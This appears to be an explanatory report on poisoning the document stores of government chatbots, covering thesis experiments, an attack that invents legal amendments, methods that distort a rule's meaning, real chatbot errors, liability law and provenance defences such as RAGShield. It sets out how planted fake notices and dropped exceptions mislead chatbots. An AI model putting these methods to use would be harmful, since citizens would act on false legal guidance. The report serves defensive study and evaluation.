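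Accuracy on untargeted questions fell by 4 points, but the margin of error ranged from a small gain to a 9-point loss. In 127 matched pairs, loosened and tightened values each succeeded 18 percent of the time. The test could detect only a large difference, so there may still be a smaller one.

#### Poisoning the knowledge graph

LightRAG also has a language model read the documents and build a knowledge graph, a network of named things and the relations between them. It answers using both the graph and the chunks. Some earlier researchers had found such graphs easy to poison, though people often hope they are harder to fake than prose. Yingyan He predicted that an attack on the graph would work better than an attack on the text.

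The graph attack chose a subject that appears in more than one part of the guidance, such as hot water, and planted passages that misstated where a rule about it applied. It succeeded on 22 of the 150 questions, against 33 for text poisoning with the same number of passages. For seven of the other 128 questions, no suitable attack could be built. The prediction that the graph attack would succeed more often was wrong, but the result doesn't firmly establish that text poisoning works better, because the difference fell short of the threshold the study needed for its seven main tests. The graph attack also removed the correct value from about half of the answers, so its lower success rate isn't a reason to treat a graph as a defence.

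Many chatbots, including GOV.UK Chat, search by embeddings without a graph of this kind, so a later run with LightRAG's graph switched off is a better guide to them. Text poisoning still reduced accuracy on the 75 targeted questions, from 92 to 71 percent of the answers given, though each question was asked only once in that run.

### Three amendments that never happened

The most striking part of the thesis is also the smallest. Yingyan He planted three invented notices, each announcing that a 2026 amendment had changed one figure in the guidance:

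- The maximum travel distance in a small block of flats went from 4.5 to 3.5 metres.
- The minimum width of certain escape stairs went from 800 to 900 millimetres.
- The height of guarding at the edge of a roof went from 1,100 to 1,000 millimetres.

The chatbot answered each question three times from the two-document store and three times from a store of 70 documents that included genuine amendment booklets. All 18 answers presented the invented figure as the current rule.

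The strict scoring counted none of the 18 answers as a successful attack. It rated ten correct and eight partly correct, because they still contained genuine values. A typical answer gave the width in the older edition as 800 millimetres, then said the amendment had raised it to 900, so a builder would use 900. An operator who tests a chatbot by looking for the right number in its answers would miss this attack.

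Three cases are too few to give a success rate, and they were chosen in advance as promising examples of the method. But there are good reasons to expect the method to work on legal material. A document announcing that a well-known fact has changed is slightly suspicious in most subjects but routine in law. British tax thresholds, for example, often change in April, and a chatbot that kept giving the old figure would be wrong. Operators therefore want their chatbots to follow the newer text, and a false notice exploits this preference.

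The model's training offers little protection against an invented amendment, because a genuine amendment from last month would also be missing from its training data. Some operators, including GDS, also deliberately stop the model from checking retrieved passages against what it learned in training. That is sensible for a service that must follow current guidance, but it leaves the model with only the retrieved passages to rely on.

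The wording of a notice doesn't show whether it is genuine, since anyone can copy the style of an official booklet. A genuine amendment has a title, a date and an issuing body, and a person can look it up in the official record. In the 70-document store, the presence of real amendments wasn't enough to expose the invented notices, because nothing in the system compared them with a list of real ones. A related problem arises without an attacker when a store holds genuine but outdated documents.

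### Why the rates are lower than in general benchmarks

A success rate of 11 to 27 percent is much lower than the 90 percent reported in 2024. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap, but no experiment has isolated their effects.

Scoring is probably a large part of it. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the chatbot's reply, and most of the later studies did the same. All 18 answers about the invented amendments would be successes under that rule, but none were under the building-regulation rule. The looser rule also counts a reply that mentions the false answer in order to reject it, and the stricter one misses a reply that gives both the correct and the false value but recommends the false one.

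Questions about rules often have several parts, too. One question in the building set asks for the stair widths for three kinds of building. If the chatbot gave one false width and two correct ones, the strict rule would not count the attack as a success, although the false width could lead to a stair that is too narrow.

The amount of competing text also differed. In the 2024 experiments, five planted texts could fill all five places in the retrieved results. LightRAG passed up to 20 chunks to the model, so correct passages nearly always remained. The size of the store explains much less, because the planted passages reached the model almost every time in both a store of 850 chunks and one of several million texts.

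The choice of model explains only some of the gap. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested a model closely related to the DeepSeek model in the thesis, and one document that simply asserted the false answer succeeded on 35 to 49 percent of their general questions. That is far below the early figures but well above the 11 to 16 percent for one passage on building rules.

An operator shouldn't take 22 percent as the rate for its own chatbot. One person wrote the questions, chose the false values and analysed the results, and He acknowledges that the questions may favour clearly stated provisions. The main attacks ran on one version of one system, with one model, in English, on two documents. A second AI model, from another company, agreed with the strict scoring on 50 of 58 answers to explanatory questions. That is reassuring, but the check covered only a fifth of the question set. A store with a single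 official passage on a subject might do worse than the building guidance did. An operator can find its own rate only by testing a private copy of its system.

### A changed number and a changed reading

Nearly everything above concerns planted documents that swap one figure or name for another. A group that wants to shift how people understand a regulation can instead leave every figure alone and misstate what the rule means.

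Take an invented town with this rule: "A household may keep up to six hens in its garden, except in the old town. The council may permit more." An altered value would turn six into sixteen. An altered interpretation might take any of these forms:

- **A dropped exception.** A guide explains that households may keep six hens and leaves out the old town.
- **A widened definition.** The guide treats ducks and geese as hens, so a household with six geese believes that the rule covers it.
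- **A permission stated as a right.** The guide tells households that they can have more hens if they apply, although the council is free to refuse.

The number six is correct in all three. A program that compares figures in the guide with figures in the rule would find nothing wrong, and a hurried reviewer might not either. The dropped exception is especially hard to notice because the guide contains nothing that contradicts the rule. Both texts can be in the model's context and appear to agree, and the chatbot may still give the shorter version to someone who lives in the old town.

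Intent is also harder to establish for a missing exception than for a changed figure. Honest guidance often omits exceptions because a page that listed them all would be unreadable, and an editor may have left one out because they thought few readers needed it. An investigator can still establish that the guide misleads people in the old town, which is enough reason to correct it.

The six studies in this section provide very little evidence of how well such attacks work. Five of them use the same three public question sets and target short factual answers. Zou and colleagues chose such questions because a specific answer is easy to score. In the building set, 113 of the 150 questions ask for a quantity and only 12 ask about a rule.

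The graph attack on the building guidance comes closest to testing a false reading, since its planted passages misstated where a rule applied. But an attempt counted as a success if a value had changed, so the 22 successes don't show how often the chatbot adopted the false scope. Unlike the passages used in text poisoning, these were also not written to match the question, so the attack's lower success rate can't show that false readings are less persuasive than false numbers.

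A false reading may be more likely to reach the answer because it doesn't openly conflict with the official text. But the official passage still contains the exception, and a careful model may include it. Researchers could find out which happens more often by asking questions about particular people. A question such as "I live in the old town. May I keep six hens?" has a yes-or-no answer, so it is as easy to score as a question about a stair width.

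## How wrong answers reach citizens, and who bears the cost

Suppose someone changes the deadline for a heating grant in an agency's guidance from 31 January to 31 March. In early January, a pensioner asks the agency's chatbot when she has to apply. The search retrieves the altered passage, and the chatbot's answer gives the deadline as 31 March. She puts the form aside until February and loses the grant because the real deadline has passed.

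The operator's own testing might not catch this. GDS scores GOV.UK Chat on six criteria, including groundedness, which means that an answer strictly follows the retrieved GOV.UK text. The pensioner's answer would pass because it repeats its source exactly. A tester would have to compare the date with the law to find the mistake.

A link under the chatbot's answer lets a citizen check it against the agency's page, but this helps only if the attacker changed the chatbot's copy and left that page correct. People who tried GOV.UK Chat told the Government Digital Service that they appreciated being able to check answers at source, though that doesn't show how often they did.

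A government's name on a chatbot gives people a reason not to check its answers. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reported that, in a pilot with 1,000 invited users, some underestimated or dismissed the risk of error because of the credibility of the GOV.UK brand, though it gives no figure for how many. The GOV.UK app now warns new users that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check the sources, according to GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). But users also told the designers that the chatbot felt more capable than they had expected from a government, and people have less reason to check a service that seems capable.

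Some pilot users said an answer had saved them a call to a helpline. That is one of the main benefits of the service, but it also means they didn't speak to a human adviser who might have recognised the wrong date.

### Copies of a wrong answer

A wrong answer can also reach people who never used the chatbot. Helpline staff might use it to look up a rule for a caller, an advice site might base an article on its answer, and a tax adviser might pass its answer on to a client. Ross Martin's *Official government AI chatbot to answer tax queries*, a note for accountants, warns firms to be careful with GOV.UK Chat and points out that they would need screenshots to document its responses. If an adviser passes on an answer without a screenshot, the client has no way of knowing that it came from a chatbot.

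An error corrected at the source can remain in copies elsewhere. According to the terms of use in GDS's *GOV.UK app*, other websites can take most of the app's content through feeds and may store edited versions of it. GDS accepts no liability for the accuracy of the resulting products.

If another chatbot indexes one of these copies, the error enters a second store. It could also return to the first store if an official drafts a new help page from the chatbot's answer. Once the agency publishes that page, the indexing program would add it to the store as genuine guidance. The false date would then appear in two official passages, and models tend to favour an answer that several passages share. This loop is plausible but has not been observed. An agency can prevent it by requiring staff to write guidance from the law rather than from the chatbot's answers.

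### Tone as a warning sign

A poisoned chatbot can give more wrong answers while sounding about as sure of itself. In the building-regulation experiment, Yingyan He compared answers from the clean and poisoned stores, counting an answer as correct only if it contained every required value. Poisoning cut accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, from 89.6 to 68.0 percent. The share of answers in strongly assertive language fell by only 4.3 points, from 62.8 to 58.6 percent, and the true change could be zero, given the margin of error. Hedging words stayed about as rare as before.

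Twelve of the 16 completely wrong answers in the poisoned run (75 percent) used strong language, compared with 56 percent of the correct ones. Sixteen answers are too few to establish that wrong answers are more assertive, but nothing in the data suggests that a reader could have identified the errors by their tone.

The model's own estimate of its confidence was no better. In a later run, with half of the questions targeted, the model rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5:

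| | Clean store | Poisoned store |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the top rating | 95% | 75% |
| Top-rated answers that were correct | 91% | 62% |
| Average gap between stated confidence and accuracy | 10 points | 31 points |
| Chance that a correct answer outranked an incorrect one | 65% | 49% |

The last row shows how often a randomly chosen correct answer was rated higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. At 49 percent, the ratings were no better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

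Some operators may plan to send only low-confidence answers to a human reviewer. In the poisoned run, about 124 answers with the top confidence rating were wrong or incomplete. Only 106 answers had a lower rating, so a reviewer who read all of them would still have missed more than half of the errors. These figures come from one model and one system, but the likely reason is general: a false statement doesn't lower a model's confidence when it is clear and appears in an official-looking passage.

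### New York's MyCity chatbot

The best-documented case of a government chatbot misstating the law involved no attacker, but it shows what citizens and officials do when the answers are wrong. New York City launched the MyCity chatbot for business owners in October 2023. The mayor's office promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages" in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*.

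Five months later, reporters tested the chatbot with ordinary questions. Their investigation, which HackerNoon republished as The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), found answers that contradicted city and federal rules. A housing lawyers' organisation found some of the errors when it ran its own test after hearing from the reporters.

| Question | MyCity's answer | The rule |
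|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, with an exception for small buildings where the landlord or their family lives |
| May a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Are there limits on rent? | No | Yes, for the city's many rent-stabilised homes |
| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a 2020 city law |
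| May an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| May a funeral business conceal its prices? | Yes | No, under a federal rule |

The same question could get different answers. One reporter had once received the correct answer about vouchers, but when ten of the outlet's staff asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. The page advised users to check answers by following the links, but many answers had no links.

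A landlord who believed MyCity's answer about vouchers would have broken the law, and a tenant would have lost a home as a result. The chatbot's wrong answers about tips and lockouts would likewise have harmed workers and tenants if employers and landlords had followed them. People harmed this way may never have used the chatbot, so they have no answer to check and no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved. It is unknown whether anyone acted on MyCity's mistakes.

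The city left the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that it was "wrong in some areas", according to the Associated Press's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), and officials added a notice telling people not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. When reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes, as The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) describes. The notice was on the web page, and the model evidently had no access to it.

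The city later improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. The chatbot was offline by 4 February 2026, about 22 months after the first report. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. Building its foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

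MyCity's errors were easy to find because they covered so many basic subjects. A reporter testing a chatbot with one poisoned rule would almost always miss the error, because finding it would require asking about that rule and already knowing the right answer.

### Tax questions put to GOV.UK Chat

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which helps people who can't afford a tax adviser, tested GOV.UK Chat in May 2026. The chatbot answered the group's question about bank interest, described earlier, fully and correctly. The group reported on its website that answers to other questions were incomplete or wrong.

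The group asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, and the chatbot said no. But British tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. If someone bought a flat to let for £150,000 and gave it away when it was worth £250,000, they could owe tax on a gain of £100,000 despite receiving no money. They would usually have 60 days to report the gift and pay the tax. A person who trusted the chatbot would probably miss that deadline, and might first learn of the tax from a letter about penalties.

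The winter fuel mistake was less obvious. The chatbot's answer began "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment", which is true only if the pensioner's total taxable income is £35,000 or less. Further down, the chatbot suggested checking this and linked to the correct guidance. A strict assessor might give the full answer partial credit, but the group worried that many people would stop at the first line.

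An attacker could exploit this habit by moving the general rule into the opening sentence and the exception into a later paragraph, without removing any qualification from the page. Operators can reduce the risk by having the chatbot put a decisive condition in the first sentence of its answer, as in "Not if your total taxable income is £35,000 or less."

### How many people one altered rule could reach

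The following calculation is an illustration with invented inputs, not an estimate for any real service. Suppose that a chatbot answers N questions a month, that a share s of them concern the altered rule, that a share p of those answers are false, and that t months pass before an audit finds the change. The number of wrong answers is

W = N × s × p × t

If the chatbot receives 100,000 questions a month, 0.5 percent of them about the altered rule, and answers a quarter of those incorrectly, it gives 125 wrong answers a month. A quarterly audit would find the change after 375 wrong answers. The table varies one input at a time.

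| Input changed | Wrong answers a month | Wrong answers before the audit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 375 |
| 10,000 questions a month | about 13 | about 38 |
| 5% of questions on the altered rule | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| 11% of those answers false | 55 | 165 |
| All of those answers false | 500 | 1,500 |
| An audit every month | 125 | 125 |
| An audit every year | 125 | 1,500 |

GOV.UK Chat's early traffic, about 15,000 questions in seven weeks, was close to the second row, but it could grow. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users in May 2026. Fewer than one in five of them would need to ask one question a month for the monthly total to reach 100,000.

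The 5 percent row could represent the weeks around a tax deadline, when many people ask about the same rule. The values for p come from the building-regulation experiment, where planted passages succeeded 11 to 27 percent of the time and invented amendments led to a wrong answer every time. One wrong answer in four is therefore a reasonable middle case, though the worst case is higher.

The total of 375 assumes that the attacker makes the change just after an audit. If the change is equally likely to come at any time, the average falls to about 188. The calculation also assumes that the audit always finds the change. If each audit has an even chance of finding it, the expected total from a change made just after an audit doubles to 750.

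An operator can't do much about N or s, but better defences reduce p and more frequent checks reduce t. Because the inputs multiply, halving p or t halves the number of wrong answers. If a subject has a seasonal peak, it helps to check it just before then, since a quarterly schedule could miss the busiest weeks.

W is the number of wrong answers and doesn't measure the losses they cause. Some people will check the answer they get, and others will have asked out of curiosity. But a landlord or employer who acts on a single wrong answer can affect dozens of tenants or workers.

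### Companies and their chatbots

Recent rulings have gone against companies whose chatbots misled customers. One was *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

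To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

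In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ordered a cosmetic clinic to stop its chatbot from crediting its two doctors with specialist titles they didn't hold. A consumer association had brought the case. The court ruled that the clinic would be responsible even if it had programmed the chatbot only with correct data, according to *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, calls the judgment a landmark, but it is not final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. It also doesn't settle whether someone who relied on a chatbot can recover a loss, because it is an order to stop an unfair commercial practice.

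Neither case applies easily to a government service. The Canadian tribunal based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between the airline and its customer, and the German court applied a law on unfair competition between businesses. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on, whereas GDS has published its terms. Under them, GDS provides the app "as is", does not guarantee that its information is accurate, and excludes liability for loss, including lost benefits and loss through negligence, as far as the law permits. GDS's separate chatbot terms add that users are responsible for checking its answers, which is close to the burden that the Canadian tribunal refused to put on Moffatt.

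### When the government gives wrong advice

Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat a chatbot as an agent of whoever deploys it, just as it treats a human employee. This rule would protect a company's customers well, but it might do very little for citizens dealing with the US government, because even wrong advice from human officials rarely binds the government.

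The leading case is *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). Farmers in Idaho applied to a federal insurer to cover their spring wheat, most of which they had sown on land where winter wheat had failed. The insurer's local committee told them the whole crop qualified. When drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court held that the insurer did not have to pay, because a published regulation excluded the resown wheat and bound the farmers whether or not they knew about it.

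The facts of *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) are even closer to those of a chatbot answering from an outdated page. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder, asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Navy staff gave him a rule that Congress had already changed, and by relying on it he lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. The Supreme Court held that wrong advice could not entitle him to the money, because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only where Congress has authorised them. The Court did not rule out every other claim based on official advice, but someone who misses a benefit because of a poisoned answer would face the same obstacle.

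A US statute requires the tax agency to cancel a penalty that results from its own incorrect written advice if the taxpayer asked in writing and gave accurate information. But the advice must come from "an officer or employee" of the agency, and a chatbot probably does not qualify.

British law protects citizens somewhat more. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, a court can sometimes hold a public body to what it has told people. In *MFK Underwriting*, a 1989 tax case, the High Court required the official statement to be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", and the taxpayer to have disclosed all the relevant facts. In *Gaines-Cooper* (2011), the Supreme Court accepted that a tax booklet could bind the tax authority, but ruled against the taxpayers because the booklet did not clearly promise what they claimed.

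A chatbot's answer is unlikely to meet that test, because it comes with a warning that it may be wrong and a one-line question seldom includes every relevant fact. Courts are also reluctant to enforce an expectation that would require an agency to break a statute, and following a poisoned answer would often require that. The citizen may do better by complaining to an ombudsman, who can recommend compensation for poor administration without deciding that the answer was binding.

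A British taxpayer who relies on a wrong answer from a chatbot still owes the tax, but can avoid a penalty for an inaccurate return if they took reasonable care. Evidence of what the chatbot told them may therefore save them money, and the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group advises people to take screenshots of its answers.

The law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky examined official tools of this kind in *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), before agencies used today's language models. They describe "simplexity", in which the government presents complicated law as simple without changing it. The simple version can be wrong for a particular person, who generally can't hold the government to it. They also argue that the burden is unequal, because wealthier people can pay advisers to find the exceptions. Under professional guidance for British tax advisers, Ross Martin notes, a firm remains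 responsible for any work it does with AI, so its client has someone to hold to account, while a person who asks the chatbot directly usually does not.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, a class that usually won't include an information chatbot. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A chatbot that only explains the rules for a housing benefit serves none of these purposes. One that asks about a person's income and rent and then tells them whether they qualify comes much closer to evaluating eligibility, particularly if officials use the result. Operators should get legal advice before adding such a feature.

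Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, these systems must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to "data poisoning", which the Act uses to mean manipulation of the training data. A document planted in a retrieval store doesn't fit that term neatly, because the store isn't training data, but the broader duty to resist outside interference probably covers it. An employee who misuses a valid login may not count as an unauthorised third party, although insiders are one of the main threats to a closed store.

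These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Act also requires providers of AI systems in any risk class to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. That rule covers an assistant such as Portugal's, but it does not require the answers to be correct.

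## Checking where a document comes from before admitting it

A false document does the least harm if the operator stops it before it is indexed. After that, someone has to find the passage, remove it and work out who received a wrong answer. Reading the text is a weak way to screen documents. Xu and colleagues note that many defences search for text that seems abnormal, while recent attacks produce fluent text that fits the surrounding collection. They recommend relying on other signals, such as a document's provenance (the record of its origin, issuer and later history). Only two of the 56 defence papers in their survey propose defences that work mainly by checking provenance or controlling which documents are admitted.

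### The admission procedure

An operator can check provenance in nine steps:

1. Name one person as the owner of each source. The owner should know who publishes it, how often it changes and whom to call if something looks wrong.
2. Fetch the document from its official publisher, not from an email, a vendor's copy or a search result.
3. Verify the publisher's digital signature or seal, if there is one.
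4. Extract the text and remove anything that a reader of the page couldn't see.
5. Compute a hash of the original file and another of the cleaned text. A hash is a short code that changes if any character of the file changes.
6. Record the document in the manifest, the list of approved documents.
7. Assign a trust level, based on the document's legal weight and the evidence for its origin.
8. Have a second person compare the entry with the publisher's copy and approve it.
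9. Index the document.

The indexing program should enforce the last step by refusing any text whose hash isn't in the manifest. Otherwise, a busy colleague could skip the other eight steps by copying a file into the right folder.

The signature check has to come before any hidden text is removed, because the removal changes the file and breaks the signature. Removing hidden text is worthwhile, since *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) cites a success rate of 74.4 percent for one hidden-text attack. One way to find such text is to turn each page into an image, read the image with character-recognition software and compare the result with the text extracted from the file.

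Here is a sample manifest entry for the guidance on the heating grant described earlier. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | HG-015, "Heating grant: who can apply and when" |
| Issuer | Department of Energy |
| Source owner | Head of grants guidance |
| Source | The page's address on the department's website |
| Type | Guidance, explaining regulation 7 of the Heating Grant Regulations |
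| Fetched | 2 November 2026, 09:14 |
| Signature | None offered; matched to the publishing system's edit record |
| Hash of original | SHA-256: 3fa9…c21e |
| Hash of cleaned text | SHA-256: 7b04…9d5a |
| Hidden text | None found |
| Trust level | 3 |
| Prepared and approved by | Two named officials, with dates |
| Replaces | HG-014 |

The hash of the original lets an inspector compare the operator's file with the publisher's. The hash of the cleaned text covers what the chatbot uses. For a web page, the first hash should cover only the main text, since a new menu or banner would otherwise look like a change to the rule. A simple trust scale might assign 1 to signed law, 2 to unsigned copies of the law, 3 to official guidance and 4 to papers by outside groups. The entry also needs the date from which the rule applies.

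Anyone who can edit both the store and the manifest can alter a document and its recorded hash together. The manifest should therefore be kept in a separate system with its own logins and a log of every change. After the building-regulation experiment, Yingyan He recommended that organisations treat the right to add documents as a privileged role.

A document store like GOV.UK Chat's is too large and changes too often for the chatbot team to approve every page by hand. The team could instead accept the publishing department's approval, provided the publishing system requires two people for each change. It could then do a second check only on pages that state thresholds, deadlines or eligibility rules.

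### What a hash and a signature prove

SHA-256, a widely used hash method, turns a file of any length into a code of 64 characters. Changing "31 January" to "31 March" in a long document gives a completely different code. The method is designed to make creating a second file with the same code infeasible. A match therefore shows that two files are the same, but not who wrote them or whether they are correct. The code remains useful long after admission, because recomputing it shows whether the stored file has changed. This is called file fixity checking, and the US Government Publishing Office (GPO), which publishes federal documents, includes it in its preservation work, according to GPO's *Digital Preservation*.

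A digital signature links a document's hash to its publisher. The publisher holds a secret number, the private key, and releases a related number, the public key. Signing software computes the document's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature was made with the matching private key and that the document hasn't changed since. According to GPO's authentication policy (2020), a digital certificate identifies the key's holder and the authority that issued the certificate. An electronic seal works in the same way as a signature but identifies an organisation rather than a person.

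| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | The file is identical to the recorded one | Who wrote it, and whether the recorded file was genuine |
| Valid signature or seal | The key's holder signed this exact file | Whether the content is right, and whether someone misused the key |
| Encrypted connection to an official site | The file came from that web domain | Who put the file there |
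| Second person's approval | Two people accepted the document | Whether both made the same mistake |

The third row matters because of the scam PDFs on government websites. A program that fetched one of them from Reginfo.gov would have had a secure connection to a real federal domain.

### What official publishers sign

The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) runs govinfo, a public website for federal documents. Every PDF on it carries a digital signature, according to GPO's *Digital Content Solutions*. GPO also signs PDFs for other agencies, adds the agency's own seal and returns the files. A US agency that publishes its guidance as PDFs can therefore have it signed without building a signing system.

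However, a chatbot indexes text, and the signature belongs to the PDF. According to an archived GPO help page, the signature doesn't carry over to copied text. If someone prints a signed file to a new PDF, the new file still shows the image of GPO's seal but has no signature, so a reviewer who looks only for the seal could approve an altered copy. A web browser may not check the signature when it opens the file. The operator needs software that validates the signature and should save the result with the manifest entry.

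The federal texts that are easiest for a program to read have a lower legal status than the signed PDFs. The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) is a consolidated text, current within two business days, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *About the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations*. But eCFR's *Part 8—Code of Federal Regulations* describes it as "not an official legal edition", and the eCFR site tells legal researchers to verify their findings against official sources. FederalRegister.gov, which publishes new rules as structured text, had a similar status according to the Federal Register's *Legal Status*, archived in 2020, and linked each document to its official PDF on govinfo. An operator can index the version that is easier for programs to read and have a program compare it with the signed PDF. A difference in a number, date or condition would be a reason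 to hold the document back.

The European Union seals the electronic edition of its Official Journal, where EU law is published, and that edition has been the authentic, legally binding one since July 2013. The EU's CheckLex tool accepts PDF and XML files, and a successful check guarantees that the edition is authentic and unchanged since it was sealed, according to the Publications Office of the EU's *Official Journal electronic signature verification*. The XML option is useful for a chatbot because programs can divide XML into provisions more reliably than they can a PDF.

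EUR-Lex's *Publication of the Official Journal* explains that since October 2023 the EU has published each act as its own authentic PDF. But the same page describes the consolidated text of the journal's governing regulation as "of documentary value only". An operator who wants readable, up-to-date law will usually prefer the consolidated text, and so needs to check it against the sealed original and each sealed amendment. A file can also change without tampering, because the Publications Office sometimes has to remove personal data from an old issue. It then publishes a new version with a notice and keeps the original in its archive.

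US states have their own model law, the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act, which requires official electronic law to be authenticated, preserved and permanently open to the public. Courts presume that an authenticated text is accurate, including in other states that have adopted the Act. Colorado's version covers agency rules that have the force of law, while Arizona's covers only its constitution, session laws and statutes, according to *UELMA Enactments*, a table kept by the American Association of Law Libraries. Arizona expected no cost to comply, while California expected to pay $135,000 to $165,000 at the start and $40,000 to $70,000 a year after that.

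More states have recently adopted the uniform act. Arkansas's version took effect in January 2026, according to Justia's *Uniform Electronic Legal Materials Act* (2025). Under the Montana Legislature's *HB 111* (2025), publishers are to consider methods compatible with those of other states, but only "to the extent practicable". A chatbot that covers several states may therefore need a different check for each.

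Content credentials from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, could one day cover ordinary web pages. A credential is a signed record of a file's origin, and its reliability depends on who signed it, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials*. People mostly know credentials from images, but version 2.4 of the specification also defines three ways to embed them in text, as described in PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. The credential can go in the page's HTML, in a visible block or comment, or in invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. A cleaning program that removes hidden text would delete a credential stored in invisible characters, which is another reason to check signatures before cleaning. If a format can't hold a credential, C2PA allows the publisher to keep it in a separate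 repository.

Most guidance pages have no signature to verify because, as Patil acknowledges, the infrastructure for signing most government documents does not yet exist. This is a problem for chatbots, which rely heavily on guidance. If the operator's own agency publishes the page, the best substitute is the publishing system's record of who edited it and who approved the edit. For another agency's page, the source owner can confirm important changes with a known contact there. Neither check is as strong as a signature, and the manifest should record which one the operator used.

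### Trust levels in RAGShield

RAGShield is a proposed defence for government chatbots. Its first version checks documents much as a software company checks components from suppliers. Each document needs an attestation, which is a signed statement of its origin tied to a hash of its contents. The system blocks documents whose signatures are missing or forged. It assigns trust labels to the documents it admits, then ranks passages by both trust and similarity to the question.

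Suppose, using invented numbers, that similarity counts for 80 percent of the score in such a ranking and trust for 20 percent. An official passage with a similarity of 0.80 and full trust of 1.0 scores 0.84. A doubtful passage that matches the question better, with a similarity of 0.90 but trust of only 0.2, scores 0.76 and ranks lower. If the official passage had a similarity of only 0.60, it would score 0.68 and rank below the doubtful one. If the search returned five passages on a subject with only two official ones, the doubtful passage would reach the model whichever ranked higher.

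RAGShield also uses taint labels, which stay attached to information as it moves from a document into an answer. A label for personal data, for example, restricts retrieval to the purpose the agency collected it for, and an audit log records each use. Similar labels could mark answers that relied on a low-trust passage. Another layer compares new documents with trusted ones and flags contradictions, including changed numbers.

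Patil tested the design with 200 questions from Natural Questions on a store of 500 passages. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Attacker | No defence | Provenance check alone | Full RAGShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Forger of signatures | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with valid credentials | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| Attacker with valid credentials who knows the design | 11% | 11% | 0% |

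The provenance check stopped every attack by outsiders and forgers but none by people with valid credentials. This is expected, since a signature identifies the signer but can't reveal bad intent. Only the comparison with trusted documents stopped the attacks by credentialed people.

The zero success rates call for some caution because the attacks were weak even without a defence. They succeeded 8 to 13 percent of the time, while Zou and colleagues reached 97 percent on questions from the same public set. The test also used only 500 passages, far fewer than a real store holds. It simulated signatures with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to create and check a code. Anyone able to check a code could also forge one, so the test provides little evidence about managing real keys and certificates across many agencies.

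Patil also reports that when an insider replaced 20 documents already in the store with copies that each had one number changed, attacks succeeded 17.5 percent of the time and RAGShield detected none of them. RAGShield checked documents as they arrived and treated those already in the store as trusted. Patil's first remedy is to record each document's hash when the service launches, so that any later change can be detected. The manifest provides these hashes, but a program must keep comparing the stored text with them.

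### Why the average guarantee fails

The first version of RAGShield also offers a mathematical guarantee. If p is the share of documents that are signed, the attack success rate with the defence is supposed to be at most

(1 − p) × the attack success rate without it

An attacker can look for a subject where the operator accepts unsigned documents, so the overall share of signed documents can overstate the protection they give. If 95 percent of documents are signed, an attack that would otherwise succeed 80 percent of the time should succeed at most 4 percent of the time, assuming attackers choose their subjects without regard to which documents are signed.

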